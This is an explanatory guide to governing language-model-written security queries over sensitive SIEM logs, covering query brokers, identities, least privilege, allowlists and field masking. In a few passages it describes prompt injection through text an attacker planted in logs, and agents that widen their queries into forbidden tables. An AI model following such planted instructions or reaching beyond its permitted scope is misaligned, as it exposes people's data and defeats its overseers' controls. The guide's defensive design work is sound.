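# Governing AI-generated security queries over sensitive logs: least privilege, approval and audit

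## How security queries work and what a language model changes

A security query is a search through the records that an organisation's computers, networks and cloud services produce. Security staff write these queries in specialised languages to find signs of an intrusion or work out what an intruder did. Several vendors now offer language models that turn a plain-English question into a query, and some of their products also run it. Governing AI-generated queries means deciding which ones may run, over which records and on whose authority, and keeping enough evidence to check those decisions later.

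### What the logs contain

Most of this searching happens in a security operations centre (SOC). *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. A small business's SOC may be one person with other duties, while a large company may run several SOCs. In either case, staff work from logs, which a security information and event management system (SIEM) collects and makes searchable.

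The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM/SOAR ingestion*, written for the teams that run such platforms, gives a good idea of what data the platforms contain. Its lists include the commands people recently ran on their computers, the web addresses they typed, and the senders, recipients, subject lines and attachment names of their email. They also include the user, public internet address and time of each remote connection through a virtual private network.

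A reader could learn from a few weeks of such records when somebody starts work, roughly where they connect from, whom they write to and about what. The logs can also contain passwords that administrators typed into commands. An intruder could use the same records to find machine names, administrator accounts and defences. Logs like these are called privileged telemetry, and only authorised staff may read them because they expose people, systems and secrets.

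### Reading a query line by line

Two common languages for searching logs are the Kusto Query Language (KQL), from Microsoft, and the Search Processing Language (SPL), from the software company Splunk. Suppose an analyst at an invented company asks:

> Which accounts created scheduled tasks on the finance servers in the last seven days?

A scheduled task is an instruction to Windows to start a program at a set time or after a set event. Software updaters rely on them, and so do intruders: Microsoft, in a 2022 analysis of a piece of malware called Tarrask, noted that attackers commonly use scheduled tasks to keep their foothold on a machine. Windows numbers the kinds of event it logs, and Microsoft's *4698(S): A scheduled task was created* gives the number that matters here. In KQL the question might become:

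```
SecurityEvent
| where TimeGenerated > ago(7d)
| where EventID == 4698
| where Computer startswith "FIN-"
| project TimeGenerated, Account, Computer
| take 100
```

The first line picks a table of Windows security events. The second keeps only events from the last seven days. The next two keep only events that record the creation of a scheduled task on a computer whose name begins with "FIN-". The `project` line chooses three columns, and `take` limits the output to 100 rows. The upright bar passes each line's output to the next. Microsoft's overview of the language compares this to a funnel that narrows a whole table to a refined answer.

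Giard points out in *Kusto Query Language Basics* that KQL returns every column in the source by default. The `project` line therefore keeps out fields that nobody asked for, as well as tidying the output.

Someone who reads KQL would probably question two parts of this query. The first is "FIN-", which doesn't appear in the analyst's question. Whoever wrote the query guessed that finance servers follow that naming pattern, so the results would omit a payroll database called HQ-SQL-04 without any warning. The second is the row limit. If routine software created several hundred tasks that week, `take 100` returns an arbitrary 100 of them, in no guaranteed order, and may leave out the one account worth worrying about.

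The query above is a hunting query, a search that someone runs once, or a few times, to test a suspicion. MITRE recommends hunting as one of the best ways to find adversaries that routine alerts miss. A detection rule is a saved query that runs continuously or on a schedule and raises alerts. Elastic's *A scheduled task was created* is a rule of this sort for the same event, and much of its text consists of exclusions: tasks that a computer's own account created, Hewlett-Packard's support software, OneDrive's updater. A hunter can glance past OneDrive in a list of results. A rule without the exclusion would raise an alert every time, on every machine, for as long as it stayed switched on. (The reverse error is quieter. An exclusion that is too wide goes on suppressing real alerts until somebody rereads the rule.)

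### When a model writes the query

Writing KQL correctly takes specialised expertise, which *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) calls a bottleneck for security teams that want to grow. An analyst has to know which table holds which events, what its columns are called and how the operators fit together. *Empowering Security Copilot with NL2KQL* (xinye-tang, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, warns that a misplaced parenthesis or a wrong function can make a query fail or return inaccurate results. Inaccurate results are harder to notice because the query still runs.

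Tools that translate plain language into queries are now an ordinary product feature. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) cites documentation for one each from Elastic, Google and Microsoft, all of which write queries in the vendor's own language. According to xinye-tang, less experienced analysts can contribute to investigations without extensive training in KQL. Microsoft similarly promises that users of its Sentinel MCP server do not need to remember tables or write well-formed queries. The server offers search tools to language models through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Microsoft also presents these tools as building blocks for agents, software that works through a task in several steps with little supervision.

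Because language models make queries easier to write, analysts and agents will probably run more of them, though this is an inference and not a measurement. Spending twenty minutes writing each search limits how many an analyst can run in a shift. A model drafts one in seconds, and an agent can run another query based on each result.

The more awkward change is that the person running the query may be unable to check it. Microsoft's Security Copilot shows users the query it has drafted, and can also run it and display the results if they choose. xinye-tang cautions that the output may not always be perfect and that users should review it. The advice is sensible, but the same post recommends the tool to people without KQL training, who are the least able to follow it. A novice looking at the finance-server query can probably recognize the seven-day range, and can look up event number 4698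 to confirm that it stands for the creation of a scheduled task, but is much less likely to notice that "FIN-" is a guess.

Better models do not solve this problem, and in one respect they make it worse. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) reports that nearly all the queries its base models wrote needed some manual change before they would run. With a method that restricted the models to permitted keywords and clause orders, 88% ran unmodified. That figure measures only syntax. A query can run and still search the wrong table, so Muzammil and colleagues score semantic accuracy, table selection and filter precision separately. When a draft failed to run, someone who understood the query language had to read and repair it. Once most drafts run at the first attempt, that unplanned review no longer happens.

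*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) raises the same concern. It assumes that, without controls, a more capable AI can increase risk because it makes broad, persuasive or unsafe queries easier to produce. This design premise fits the syntax results well enough, but the paper does not test it.

### How a read-only query does harm

A KQL query cannot change data. Microsoft defines a Kusto query as a read-only request that processes data and returns results. Commands that modify data start with a dot, which a query cannot do, so nobody can embed one in a query. Not every language separates the two. SPL, for example, has commands that write, send or delete data. De La Cruz and colleagues accept that read-only queries are less dangerous than automation that disconnects machines or disables accounts, but they say such queries still carry risks, including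 exposed data, cost, strain on the platform and misleading results.

Exposure is the risk with the best-documented case, though that case involved no language model or SIEM. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported that applications at Facebook had written users' passwords, unencrypted, into internal logs, in some cases since 2012. An unnamed employee told the outlet that access records showed some 2,000 engineers or developers making about nine million queries for data that contained those passwords. Facebook said it had found no sign that anyone had misused the passwords or searched for them deliberately. If that is right, millions of routine queries reached passwords that the people running them had no need to see.

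The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* found in 2024 that logging the passwords was itself a personal data breach, even though no misuse had been proven. The fines came to €91 million, of which €75 million was for inadequate security measures and the rest for failures to notify and document the breach. The Commission did not penalise the nine million queries. But people see the contents of such a store through a query tool, and a model that drafts broad searches for anyone who asks would make those contents easier to reach.

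De La Cruz and colleagues identify cost as a risk but don't price an example, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose a platform charges for each gigabyte a query scans, and a table grows by 200 gigabytes a day and keeps a year of data. With its seven-day filter, the finance-server query scans at most 1,400 gigabytes. Without the filter, it scans 73,000 gigabytes and costs about 52 times as much. The output may look much the same because `take 100` still limits it to a hundred rows, and nothing on the analyst's screen would show the extra cost before the bill arrived. An agent that repeated the search every hour would incur that cost 24 times a day.

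One person's queries can block colleagues' searches when they share a quota. In Microsoft's advanced hunting service, each customer organisation has a fixed allotment of processing capacity. When the organisation has used all of it, Microsoft blocks further queries until after the next 15-minute cycle. In *Advanced hunting API CpuQuotaExceeded*, a threat hunter posting as zlate81 (2025) reported hitting this limit "quite often". The error message in the post gave a wait of 2,194 seconds, or more than 36 minutes, which is a long time to be without search during an intrusion. The hunter's first question was how to find out what was using the quota. This is one user's complaint, and nothing in it points to AI.

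Microsoft limits the damage by applying its quotas separately to manual queries and custom detection rules, so a runaway manual query does not necessarily stop the rules from raising alerts. The service also limits each query to 100,000 rows and ten minutes. These limits protect the platform better than they protect the people whose data is in the logs, because a single query can still return 100,000 email subject lines.

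The last harm is a wrong answer. In the running example, the finance-server query can return an empty table even if an intruder created scheduled tasks. According to Microsoft's Tarrask analysis, Windows does not record event 4698 unless an administrator turns the auditing on. If nobody did so on the finance servers, an analyst could easily misread the empty table as showing that nobody created a task.

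The malware in that analysis shows why the mistake would matter. Its operators, a state-sponsored group that Microsoft then called HAFNIUM, created a task named "WinUpdate" to restore dropped connections to their own servers. They then deleted a registry value to hide the task from the usual Windows task lists. An analyst who checked those lists and also ran the query would find no sign of the task while the intruder was still active. Each part of this scenario is real, but the combination is hypothetical, since Microsoft does not report that any investigation went wrong in this way.

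If a query for newly created scheduled tasks returns nothing, an experienced hunter might ask whether the servers log that event at all. A novice who reads a model's fluent summary ("no accounts created scheduled tasks in this period") has little reason to ask, and may close the case.

### The path of a query

The controls against these harms apply at different steps between question and answer. De La Cruz and colleagues propose a process in which the model may suggest and explain but separate software decides what runs; they have not shown that it works in production. An analyst makes a request, such as the question about the finance servers, and gives a reason for it. The model drafts a query, which at this stage is only text. A query broker, the software between the model and the logs, checks the draft against the organisation's rules on sources, time range and size, then allows, changes,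 refuses or escalates it. If the search touches sensitive data, an authorised person must approve it. The broker then runs the query from a read-only account. The result goes back to the analyst, and perhaps to the model for a summary, which needs care because command lines and email subjects can contain text that an attacker wrote. The system records who asked, what the model drafted, what the broker and the approver decided, what ran, and what the analyst concluded from the answer.

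## Deciding what the model may do and under whose identity

A language model can take part in one step between a question and its answer, or in nearly all of them. An organisation has to decide how many steps to involve it in and whose permissions apply when a query runs. It is worth deciding both before installing a product, because products come with defaults for each.

### Four ways to divide the work

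The most cautious arrangement gives the model no connection to the logs. The model writes a query in a chat window, and a person copies it into the SIEM and runs it. dstreefkerk (2025), a practitioner, used Anthropic's model Claude this way to build queries in a lab installation of Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. Claude's drafts of advanced queries almost always had bugs, so dstreefkerk pasted in the error messages and Claude returned corrections until the query worked. Newer models probably need fewer rounds of correction.

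Copying and pasting keeps the model from running anything, but the model still receives whatever log contents the analyst pastes. An analyst who pastes in an alert for context sends privileged telemetry to whoever hosts the model, which is the first step in the ungoverned workflow that De La Cruz and colleagues describe. The query also runs with every permission the analyst has. This arrangement suits a small team that reads KQL well, wants a model's help a few times a week and has agreed on what nobody may paste, but it may not last. dstreefkerk later connected Claude directly to Sentinel to "cut out the middle man", which removed the person who saw each query before it ran.

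A library of saved queries gives the model a connection but little freedom. People write and test the queries, and the model picks one and supplies the missing values. Microsoft lets a team save a KQL query as a tool and turn some of its values into parameters, each with a description to help an agent fill it in. A saved version of the finance-server query could fix the table, event number, columns and row limit, so the model would supply only the number of days and the name of a server group. If that name points to a list that the infrastructure team maintains, nobody has to guess that the right servers start with "FIN-", and the search again includes the payroll database, HQ-SQL-04.

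With such a library, the model cannot query a new table or add a column of email subjects, but it can still choose the wrong query. Models select tools largely by name and description. Windows logs the creation of a scheduled task and a later change to it under different event numbers, so the model might confidently answer a question about changed tasks with results about new ones. Query parameters can also be too loose. *Splunk MCP Server 2.0*, a Splunk product announcement by Radidiya, describes a tool that runs saved searches by name and lets the caller change the time range. Unless another control limits that range, a caller can turn a seven-day search into a search of the whole year.

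The library's main drawback is the work of writing, testing and repairing it. It also cannot cover questions that nobody foresaw. It suits the questions a SOC asks every day and agents that work overnight unsupervised.

Letting the model write its own queries and run them under the analyst's permissions removes the need for both the copying and the library. Microsoft offers a tool that runs a KQL query written by the model against the Sentinel data lake, a long-term store of security logs, and returns the raw rows. In an example Microsoft published, a user asked in one sentence for the three users most at risk and the reasons. Without further input, the agent searched the catalogue, found four relevant tables among those the user could read, and searched again with broader terms. Its first query failed, so it rewrote the query, got its results, and ran one more for details of the accounts.

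An agent that runs with the analyst's permissions can query any table, field or date range the analyst can access, but nothing beyond that. This can be acceptable when the analyst is an experienced threat hunter who follows each query as it runs and whose account has little access beyond what the work requires.

The same run is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model. The agent treated a failed query as a fault to repair, which makes it useful. But if only a sentence in its instructions keeps it away from the email tables, it may well include them in its next rewrite after two failed attempts elsewhere, and nothing would stop that query from running. If the agent's account or the software between it and the logs blocks access to those tables, rewriting the query won't get around the limit.

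### A query broker, component by component

A query broker is meant to keep some of that flexibility without letting the model decide whether a query runs. De La Cruz and colleagues divide the job among six components, using a suspicious scheduled task as their example.

The language model acts as the planner, turning the analyst's request into a structured plan that states which sources to search, what to look for and what the plan assumes. The analyst can read the plan, but nothing can execute it. A retrieval component gives the model current descriptions of tables and columns, approved query templates and written procedures, so that it is less likely to invent a column. Someone must keep those descriptions up to date, or the model will rely on outdated columns. A template resolver then matches the plan to an approved KQL pattern and fills in the permitted parameters.

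The resulting query goes to the broker, which applies limits on source, time range and size. The broker also checks who is asking, how much the query may cost and whether the search needs approval. Of the broker's possible decisions, changing the query needs the closest attention. If the broker cuts a request for 90 days to 30, the query still runs, and the analyst may assume the results cover all 90 days. De La Cruz and colleagues list an unexplained modification among their signs of failure, so the analyst should see what changed and why.

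Each source has its own adapter, which runs what the broker has approved. The adapter uses a read-only account with only the permissions that source requires. The last component puts results from different sources into a common format and records what the analyst concluded from them.

This design is less flexible than it looks. Queries against live data derive from approved templates, so the system may refuse an unusual question simply because no template covers it. De La Cruz and colleagues treat refusals as information for managers, a sign that the request went beyond policy, that a template is missing, or that the organisation needs to reconsider which sources are open. That is sensible in the weeks after an incident, but an analyst who needs an answer quickly during one will probably write the query by hand.

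We don't yet know how well any of this works. The broker is still a design proposal without production results, and the evidence supports the claim that the design is plausible and ready for engineering review. De La Cruz and colleagues propose to compare analysts on matched tasks under four conditions: hand-written KQL, a fixed library, AI-generated queries without a broker, and the full design. The experiment would be useful, but they have not reported running it. They also accept that a cautious broker could improve governance but block too much legitimate work to be worth having.

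A model that holds no credentials cannot run a query, whatever it drafts. That follows from the design, but a trial would have to show whether the broker's rules stop bad drafts, let good ones through, and leave analysts willing to use the broker.

The upkeep is considerable, since templates, table descriptions, policies and adapters all need owners. The arrangement suits a large SOC with sensitive logs and staff of mixed skill. If an organisation does not yet review access or assign owners to its detection content, De La Cruz and colleagues warn against treating a broker as a substitute.

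A broker controls only the queries that pass through it. Radidiya opens with two situations that many administrators will recognise: someone on the security team has an AI coding assistant open beside the Splunk console, and an engineer has written a script that feeds search results to a model. If analysts can connect their own assistants to the logs with their own accounts, the queries that most need a broker may never reach it.

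### Delegated and service identities

Every query runs under an account, and the SIEM grants or refuses access based on that account, regardless of what prompted the query. A tool with a delegated identity uses the permissions of the person who called it, while a tool with a service identity has its own account and permissions. The connector between Sentinel's MCP tools and Logic Apps, Microsoft's automation service, supports both. It can act on behalf of the signed-in user or a managed identity, which is an account that Microsoft's cloud maintains for a program.

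With delegation, the agent uses the user's identity, so the access log names a person. Radidiya points out that revoking a user in Splunk also revokes the user's agent, because both have the same identity. But delegation requires a person to have signed in, which is awkward for an agent that starts in response to an overnight alert. A service identity can work at any hour, and it keeps working after the engineer who set it up has left. Its log entries name a program, so the organisation must record separately who made the request.

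Service identities also raise a problem that Norm Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy described a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the computer's billing file was also stored. A user who had no right to access the billing file gave its name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler, which did have that right, overwrote the billing records. The compiler was a deputy with authority from both the system and the user, and it had no way to determine which authority a given action should rest on.

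A query tool with its own account can fail in the same way. Suppose a junior analyst may read 15 tables and the tool's account may read 40. If the tool checks only whether its own account can run a query, the analyst can read at least 25 tables that the organisation had decided to withhold. The account may also have more access than anyone intended. De La Cruz and colleagues identify `ThreatHunting.Read.All` as the relevant permission for Microsoft's advanced hunting interface, and the `All` suggests broad access that should concern a security architect.

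Sentinel raises a similar issue when it uses a special service account to run playbooks, which are automated responses such as disabling a user. Once an administrator gives that account permission over a group of resources, any automation rule can run any playbook in the group, according to Microsoft. Anyone who can write a rule can therefore use the account's permission to run those playbooks.

The usual remedy is for the tool to check the requester's rights as well as its own before it acts. Delegation does this automatically because the tool acts only with the requester's rights. But it does not help against prompt injection, where text in the data steers the model. The model is then the deputy, using the analyst's permissions to follow instructions that an attacker wrote into a log. All the permission checks pass because the analyst does have access, but a limit tied to the task would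 still apply.

### Combining three limits

The query should therefore reach only what three separate limits all allow:

```
effective access = user rights ∩ tool rights ∩ case scope
```

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". User rights are the tables the requester may read. Tool rights are the tables the organisation has made available to the tool. Case scope is the tables needed for the current investigation.

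If an analyst may read 120 tables, the tool may read 40, and the case requires 6, the query may reach at most 6. Without the case scope, the limit rises to 40 tables, 34 of which are unrelated to the case. If the tool's limit is also removed, the agent can read all 120.

The query can reach at most 6 logs because the three sets may not overlap fully. If the payroll application's log is one of the six but the organisation has not opened it to the tool, the query reaches only 5. The analyst can search the payroll log by hand, or someone with the authority can add it to the tool's list. The software should not switch to whichever account has access, because that would recreate the confused deputy problem.

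SIEM products already manage user rights, and most organisations can set tool rights through a separate account or the tool's settings. Case scope usually takes extra work, because somebody has to write it in a form that software can check and keep it where the model cannot edit it. Microsoft's query tool accepts an identifier that limits a search to one workspace (a separate collection of logs). The parameter is optional and the caller supplies it, so it helps an agent search the right workspace but does not stop the agent from searching others.

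Cases grow as analysts find new evidence. An investigation that begins with scheduled tasks may turn up a suspicious mail-forwarding rule on the second day and then need email tables. Analysts will probably start with narrow access if they can widen it in ten minutes by giving a reason, but if widening it takes a day, they will learn to ask for all 40 tables at the start.

### What Microsoft and Splunk require

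A user needs at least the Security Reader role to list and invoke Microsoft's Sentinel MCP tools, though the incident triage tools follow the user's existing permissions. Microsoft accepts managed identities and service principals, which are accounts for applications, on the same terms as people. It also accepts two higher roles, Security Operator and Security Administrator, but both can write to data lake tables, which a read-only tool doesn't need to do.

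Microsoft suggests the Sentinel Contributor role for service principals that do automated management. Because a Contributor can create and edit detection rules, an administrator who followed this suggestion for a query agent would let the agent change the alerts that might catch its mistakes.

Splunk separates permission to use the MCP server from permission to read logs. The `mcp_tool_execute` capability lets a user call the server's tools, and `mcp_tool_admin` lets an administrator manage them and create access tokens. Radidiya writes that a tool runs as the user who called it, with that user's existing permissions for each index, Splunk's name for a store of logs. Since version 1.3, administrators have also been able to map roles to individual tools. A user without the right role can't see the tool in the list or call it.

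The mapping is optional, but it lets an organisation enforce the saved-query arrangement on the server. The organisation could give junior analysts the tool that runs saved searches and reserve the one that accepts free-form SPL for senior hunters. An administrator can also withhold `mcp_tool_execute` from someone who regularly reads logs, so that they can use Splunk directly but not through an agent. Microsoft gives access to its MCP tools through a role that many analysts already hold for other reasons, and an organisation has to contact customer support to turn the tools off.

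The two companies also handle sign-in differently. Splunk's *OAuth for MCP Server* describes a browser sign-in using OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password, so the AI client's settings hold no long-lived credential. The feature requires Splunk Cloud on Amazon's infrastructure. Customers who run Splunk on their own machines, or on Microsoft's or Google's cloud, must use tokens, and anyone who copies a settings file containing a token can use it. Splunk advises a separate OAuth registration for each client application so that an administrator can revoke one application's access without affecting the others. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft recommends one registered application with delegated access for all custom Sentinel tools, and a separate secret for each collection of tools.

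### When the analyst's own role is broad

In Radidiya's summary of the Splunk approach, an agent working for an analyst "sees exactly what that analyst sees". Microsoft makes the stronger claim that its role checks enforce least privilege, but whether they do depends on the role.

The US standards institute NIST defines least privilege in control AC-6 of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). Organisations should allow users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. One of the control's enhancements, AC-6(8), addresses the confused deputy problem by having organisations prevent specified software from running with higher privileges than the person using it. Delegated identity meets AC-6(8) but can still fall well short of AC-6. For example, an agent that inherits an analyst's access to 120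 tables for a case that needs 6 has twenty times the access its task requires.

Microsoft's MCP server, for example, requires at least the Security Reader role, which appears to be broad. Microsoft says the role gives read access to every workspace in the data lake. It also advises customers to prefer narrower roles because global ones, including Security Reader, often expose more than an organisation would want its SOC to have. The effect could be worse than giving only the agent too much access, because role assignments add up. An analyst with permission for a single workspace who receives Security Reader to use the MCP tools can then read every workspace by hand as well.

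An agent acting for an analyst gets no new permissions, even if it reads the email tables, because the analyst could already read them. In practice, though, it can use far more of the analyst's access than the analyst does. A person with access to 120 tables uses perhaps a dozen, because they have limited time and don't recognize the other names. An agent can search the catalogue for anything relevant and query it a few seconds later, so permissions that were harmless because nobody used them come into routine use.

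An agent can start with access to only the tables a case needs and get more when the case calls for them. Investigators cannot know in advance where the evidence will be, which is a fair reason to let a few senior hunters read widely but a weaker reason to let every agent session do so from its first query.

An organisation can narrow what agents inherit in several ways. Microsoft supports permissions for a single workspace or for particular tables, which the next section covers. It has also introduced row-level scoping, so two analysts who query the same table each see only the records assigned to them. Anyone who relies on these limits should use a test account to check that they apply to queries made through the MCP server and that Security Reader does not override them. Splunk administrators should also check which data a role can reach. A single query in the newer SPL2 language can now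 span federated providers (other data stores connected to the same Splunk deployment), so an analyst may see data beyond the local indexes the role was designed for.

Saved queries can also help, and Microsoft recommends them as a way to prescribe exactly which data agents can reach. But they restrict an agent only if it has no free-form query tool. If an organisation leaves the free-form collection connected, saved queries mostly add convenience. Microsoft requires the Security Reader or Global Reader role to call a custom tool, and Security Reader also gives access to the tool that runs any KQL.

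### Separating the roles

Narrow permissions do not help much if one person can widen them, use the wider access and then alter the record. Under NIST's control AC-5, separation of duties, an organisation identifies the duties that different people should hold and sets system permissions to keep those duties separate. In its commentary, NIST gives the example that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit function.

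De La Cruz and colleagues assign accountability similarly. Detection engineers own the templates, a security architect owns the identities and what the adapters can access, and an AI governance lead reviews the records of agents' actions. The table below groups the work into five roles, lists the combinations of roles to forbid, and includes a version that three people can staff.

| Role | Work | The same person must not | In a team of three |
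|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Names the case, gives the reason, reads the result | Approve the request or widen its case scope | Either of two analysts |
| Template owner | Writes and repairs saved queries | Accept their own changes to a shared query | One analyst writes, the other reviews |
| Approver | Accepts or refuses sensitive queries and wider scopes | Have made the request, or be able to edit the record of the decision | The analyst who did not make the request |
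| Platform administrator | Manages accounts, tokens, tool settings and the broker | Approve queries, or change or delete audit records | The third member, who neither requests nor approves |
| Auditor | Samples requests, approvals and changes to settings | Hold any of the other four roles | Someone outside the team, such as an internal auditor |

The language model can help a requester or template owner with drafting, but it should hold none of the five roles. An approval that a model issues to itself or another agent should not count.

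Product permissions can undo this division without anyone noticing. According to Splunk's *Connecting to the MCP Server and settings*, creating a token requires `mcp_tool_admin` and a second capability, which covers either the person's own tokens or everybody's. An administrator with the wider version can create a token for any user, so they could search as an analyst, and the access log would presumably show the analyst. Splunk lists these tokens on its general token page, so an auditor can compare them with the people who asked for one. In a team of three, where the administrator will almost certainly hold both capabilities, that comparison is worth doing every month.

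Administrators can also give analysts too much power without meaning to. *Splunk-MCP-Server-official*, a page about version 1.0.1 of the server from Splunk's parent company, Cisco, gives a sample role for MCP users with both capabilities enabled. Anyone who copies it into a live system makes every MCP user a tool administrator, able to register new tools and change the server's limits. Even a careful administrator may be tempted to grant `mcp_tool_admin`, because Splunk requires it for users to create their own tokens. OAuth avoids this problem where it is available. Elsewhere, the administrator can issue tokens with expiry dates and withhold the capability from analysts.

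In Microsoft's service, the weak point is the template, the saved query behind each custom tool. Creating or changing a custom tool requires at least the Security Operator role, while using one requires only Security Reader, which separates the template owner from the requester reasonably well. But according to *Microsoft Sentinel MCP server* (Amdursky, 2025), the service keeps each tool synced to the latest version of its saved query, so an edit reaches every connected agent immediately. If a reviewer approved the tool in March and a colleague removed its date filter in April, agents are running a query that nobody approved. A team can keep reviewed copies of its queries in a version-controlled repository and compare them with the live ones each week. Because Security Operator also grants permission to write to data lake tables, audit records should be stored where template owners cannot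 access them.

The version for three people is weak during holidays, because when one analyst is away, the other has nobody to approve a sensitive query. A named manager outside the team is a better stand-in than the administrator, who is more convenient but could then both approve a search and issue the token that runs it. The manager may not read KQL, but can still judge a request that states in plain words whose records the query would open, over what period, and why the analyst needs them for the case.

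## Choosing which logs and fields the model may reach

In the formula for effective access, an organisation sets the tool's rights once for all users. It uses a source allowlist, which names the tables or indexes the tool may query, and the software refuses queries to any other source. Each entry should also specify the permitted fields and purposes, because one table can hold both a harmless timestamp and a password.

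### Building the allowlist

The work starts with an inventory of the log sources, the people responsible for each schema (the table's columns and their types), and the queries already in use. This is the first step in De La Cruz and colleagues' adoption roadmap. The inventory should come from the SIEM's own settings, not from asking an agent which tables exist. Microsoft lists more than 60 Sentinel tables that its catalogue search for agents doesn't support, including audit logs from Slack and GitHub. An agent that already knows the name of a table missing from that search may still be able to access it.

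Each table needs a named owner, usually from the team that runs the system behind the logs. For example, the messaging team knows that the subject line of an email from HR can disclose a dismissal, while the SOC may not know this. If nobody will own a table, it stays off the list of tables the model may query.

The owner marks each field as safe to return, safe only when masked, or withheld. Free-text fields need the most care because their names give little idea of what people have typed into them, so the owner should read some real rows before deciding. The owner also records the purposes for which staff may search the table. A specific purpose such as "suspected account takeover" gives an approver grounds to reject a search for people who start work late, whereas "security" is too broad to exclude anything.

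Refusing by default matters most when new tables are added. In Log Analytics, the service that stores Sentinel's workspaces, an administrator can write an access condition that blocks everything except what it names, or a permissive one that allows everything except what it names. Under the permissive version, a newly connected table is open from its first row, before anybody has classified it. The walkthrough in Microsoft's *Manage table-level access in a Log Analytics workspace* uses the permissive version to close two tables and leave the rest open, so anyone who copies it for an agent gets a blocklist.

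Finally, each entry needs a review date, after which it lapses unless the owner renews it. Between reviews, De La Cruz and colleagues propose using an automated test that blocks any change that expands table access.

An invented company's list might begin like this:

| Table | Owner | Withhold or mask | Permitted purpose | What an agent gets | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigninLogs (sign-ins) | Identity team | Mask precise location | Suspected account takeover | Rows from the last 30 days | March 2027 |
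| SecurityEvent (Windows security events) | Server team | Withhold command lines and task contents | Suspected intrusion on a server | Rows from the last 30 days | March 2027 |
| CommonSecurityLog (firewall events) | Network team | Withhold full web addresses | Tracing connections to a suspect address | Rows from the last 14 days | June 2027 |
| DeviceProcessEvents (programs started) | Endpoint team | Withhold command lines | Suspected malware | Rows for computers named in the case | January 2027 |
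| EmailEvents (email metadata) | Messaging team | Withhold subject lines | Phishing or stolen mail | Column names; rows only by temporary extension | January 2027 |
| IdentityInfo (HR-linked identity data) | HR systems manager | Withhold manager, phone and address | Confirming who holds an account in an open case | Column names only | January 2027 |

The finance-server query fits this list because it needs only the time, account and computer from SecurityEvent. An analyst would naturally ask next what program each task starts. That information is in the task's contents, which are not on the list, so the analyst would have to read them by hand.

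### What table and row permissions leave open

A list of permitted logs and fields does not restrict access if it exists only in a spreadsheet. A query broker that correctly identifies every table a query names can enforce the list, but permissions in the logging platform also cover queries that never pass through the broker.

Table permissions are the simplest of these. In Log Analytics, people with access to particular tables can retrieve data only from those tables, though they can see the names of all the others. Permissions from different roles add up, so the standard Reader and Contributor roles override these limits, and an administrator who assigns a narrow role must also remove any broad one. If the workspace is set to accept permissions on the underlying machine or service as well as on the workspace itself, Log Analytics also ignores the table and row conditions for anyone who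 can read that resource.

A Splunk index can mix many kinds of event, so permission for one may open far more than a case needs.

Row conditions narrow access further by restricting which records can be read within a table. In one of Microsoft's examples, staff may read all sign-in records except the chief executive's. That condition protects only one table, so the executive's name would still appear in the email logs and probably in the name of a laptop.

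Sentinel's newer scoping feature instead tags rows as they arrive. An administrator could tag every row whose location is Spain and let the Spanish team see only those. The feature does not tag rows that arrived before a tagging rule existed, and it does not support tables from Defender XDR, Microsoft's product for detecting attacks on computers, accounts and email. In the invented company, scoping would therefore leave out the tables of process events and email metadata, two of those that most need it, because both come from Defender XDR.

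Broader roles also override scopes. In Microsoft's example, a person's organisation-wide Global Reader role lifts the restriction on some tables. Security Reader, one of the roles that give access to Sentinel's MCP tools, could plausibly do the same, which is one reason to check the limits with a test account.

Microsoft warns that Sentinel's access conditions do not protect data copied out of the original table, which can happen when someone hunts, bookmarks a row or opens an incident. Exported data also loses the conditions. An agent with no access to the EmailEvents table might still read an email subject that an analyst saved to an incident.

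### Restricted views and masked fields

Table and row permissions don't restrict columns, so a query can return every field of the rows it is allowed to read. Microsoft has suggested Power BI reports for people who should see only some fields of an event, but these reports are little help to an agent that writes KQL.

A caller who can use a saved function that returns only the safe columns can probably also query the underlying table directly. The table's access conditions also apply to any function that uses the table, so the function appears to run with the caller's own access. Copying the permitted columns into a second table and giving the agent access only to that table is a stronger restriction, but the copy takes up storage and needs upkeep when the original changes.

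Splunk's *Protect PII, PHI, and other sensitive data with field filters* describes filters that, during a search, remove a field or replace its value with either a string such as XXXX or a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the value. The stored events do not change, and administrators can exempt chosen roles. An agent acting for a manager whose role is exempt would presumably be exempt too.

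Field filters apply only during a search, so sensitive values can remain readable in saved results. Splunk's *Limitations on using field filters in your environment* describes a scheduled search that runs under an exempt administrator role and saves its results to a summary index. When a restricted user searches that index, the filter hashes the `host` field, but the true host name remains in plain text under `orig_host`. Field filters also do not cover federated searches of remote data. Splunk advises customers of Enterprise Security, its main product for SOCs, not to use field filters in production until they have planned around the search commands that the filters restrict.

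Masking by field name fails when the secret is inside another field. Suppose an administrator connects to a shared folder by typing:

```
net use \\FIN-FS-02\payroll /user:svc_backup Winter-2026!
```

The last word is a password, and the whole line goes into the command-line column, so a filter on a column called `password` would miss it. Software can blank out text that follows `/user:`, but another program may take its password after `-p` or in a web address. Withholding the whole column is safer, though it removes some of the best evidence of what an intruder did. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent the program's name and start time and leave the command line for a person to open.

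Hashing always turns the same name into the same code, so an analyst can follow one account through several tables without learning whose it is. But unless the system mixes a secret value into the calculation, someone with the staff directory can hash 5,000 addresses in well under a second and look for a match. Joining tables can also identify people, even without computing any hashes. If a masked account always signs in from Tromsø and the company has only one employee there, a join with the HR-linked table reveals whose account it is. The allowlist can reduce this risk by requiring approval to join two tables, even when each is acceptable alone.

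### Names, rows and stored prompts

Where log data goes after a query reads it matters as much as which data the query can read. A model may see only the names of tables and columns, or it may also see the rows that queries return. In either case, the company hosting the model may store what it receives. Each of these exposures calls for a different control, although people often describe them all as "giving the AI access to our logs".

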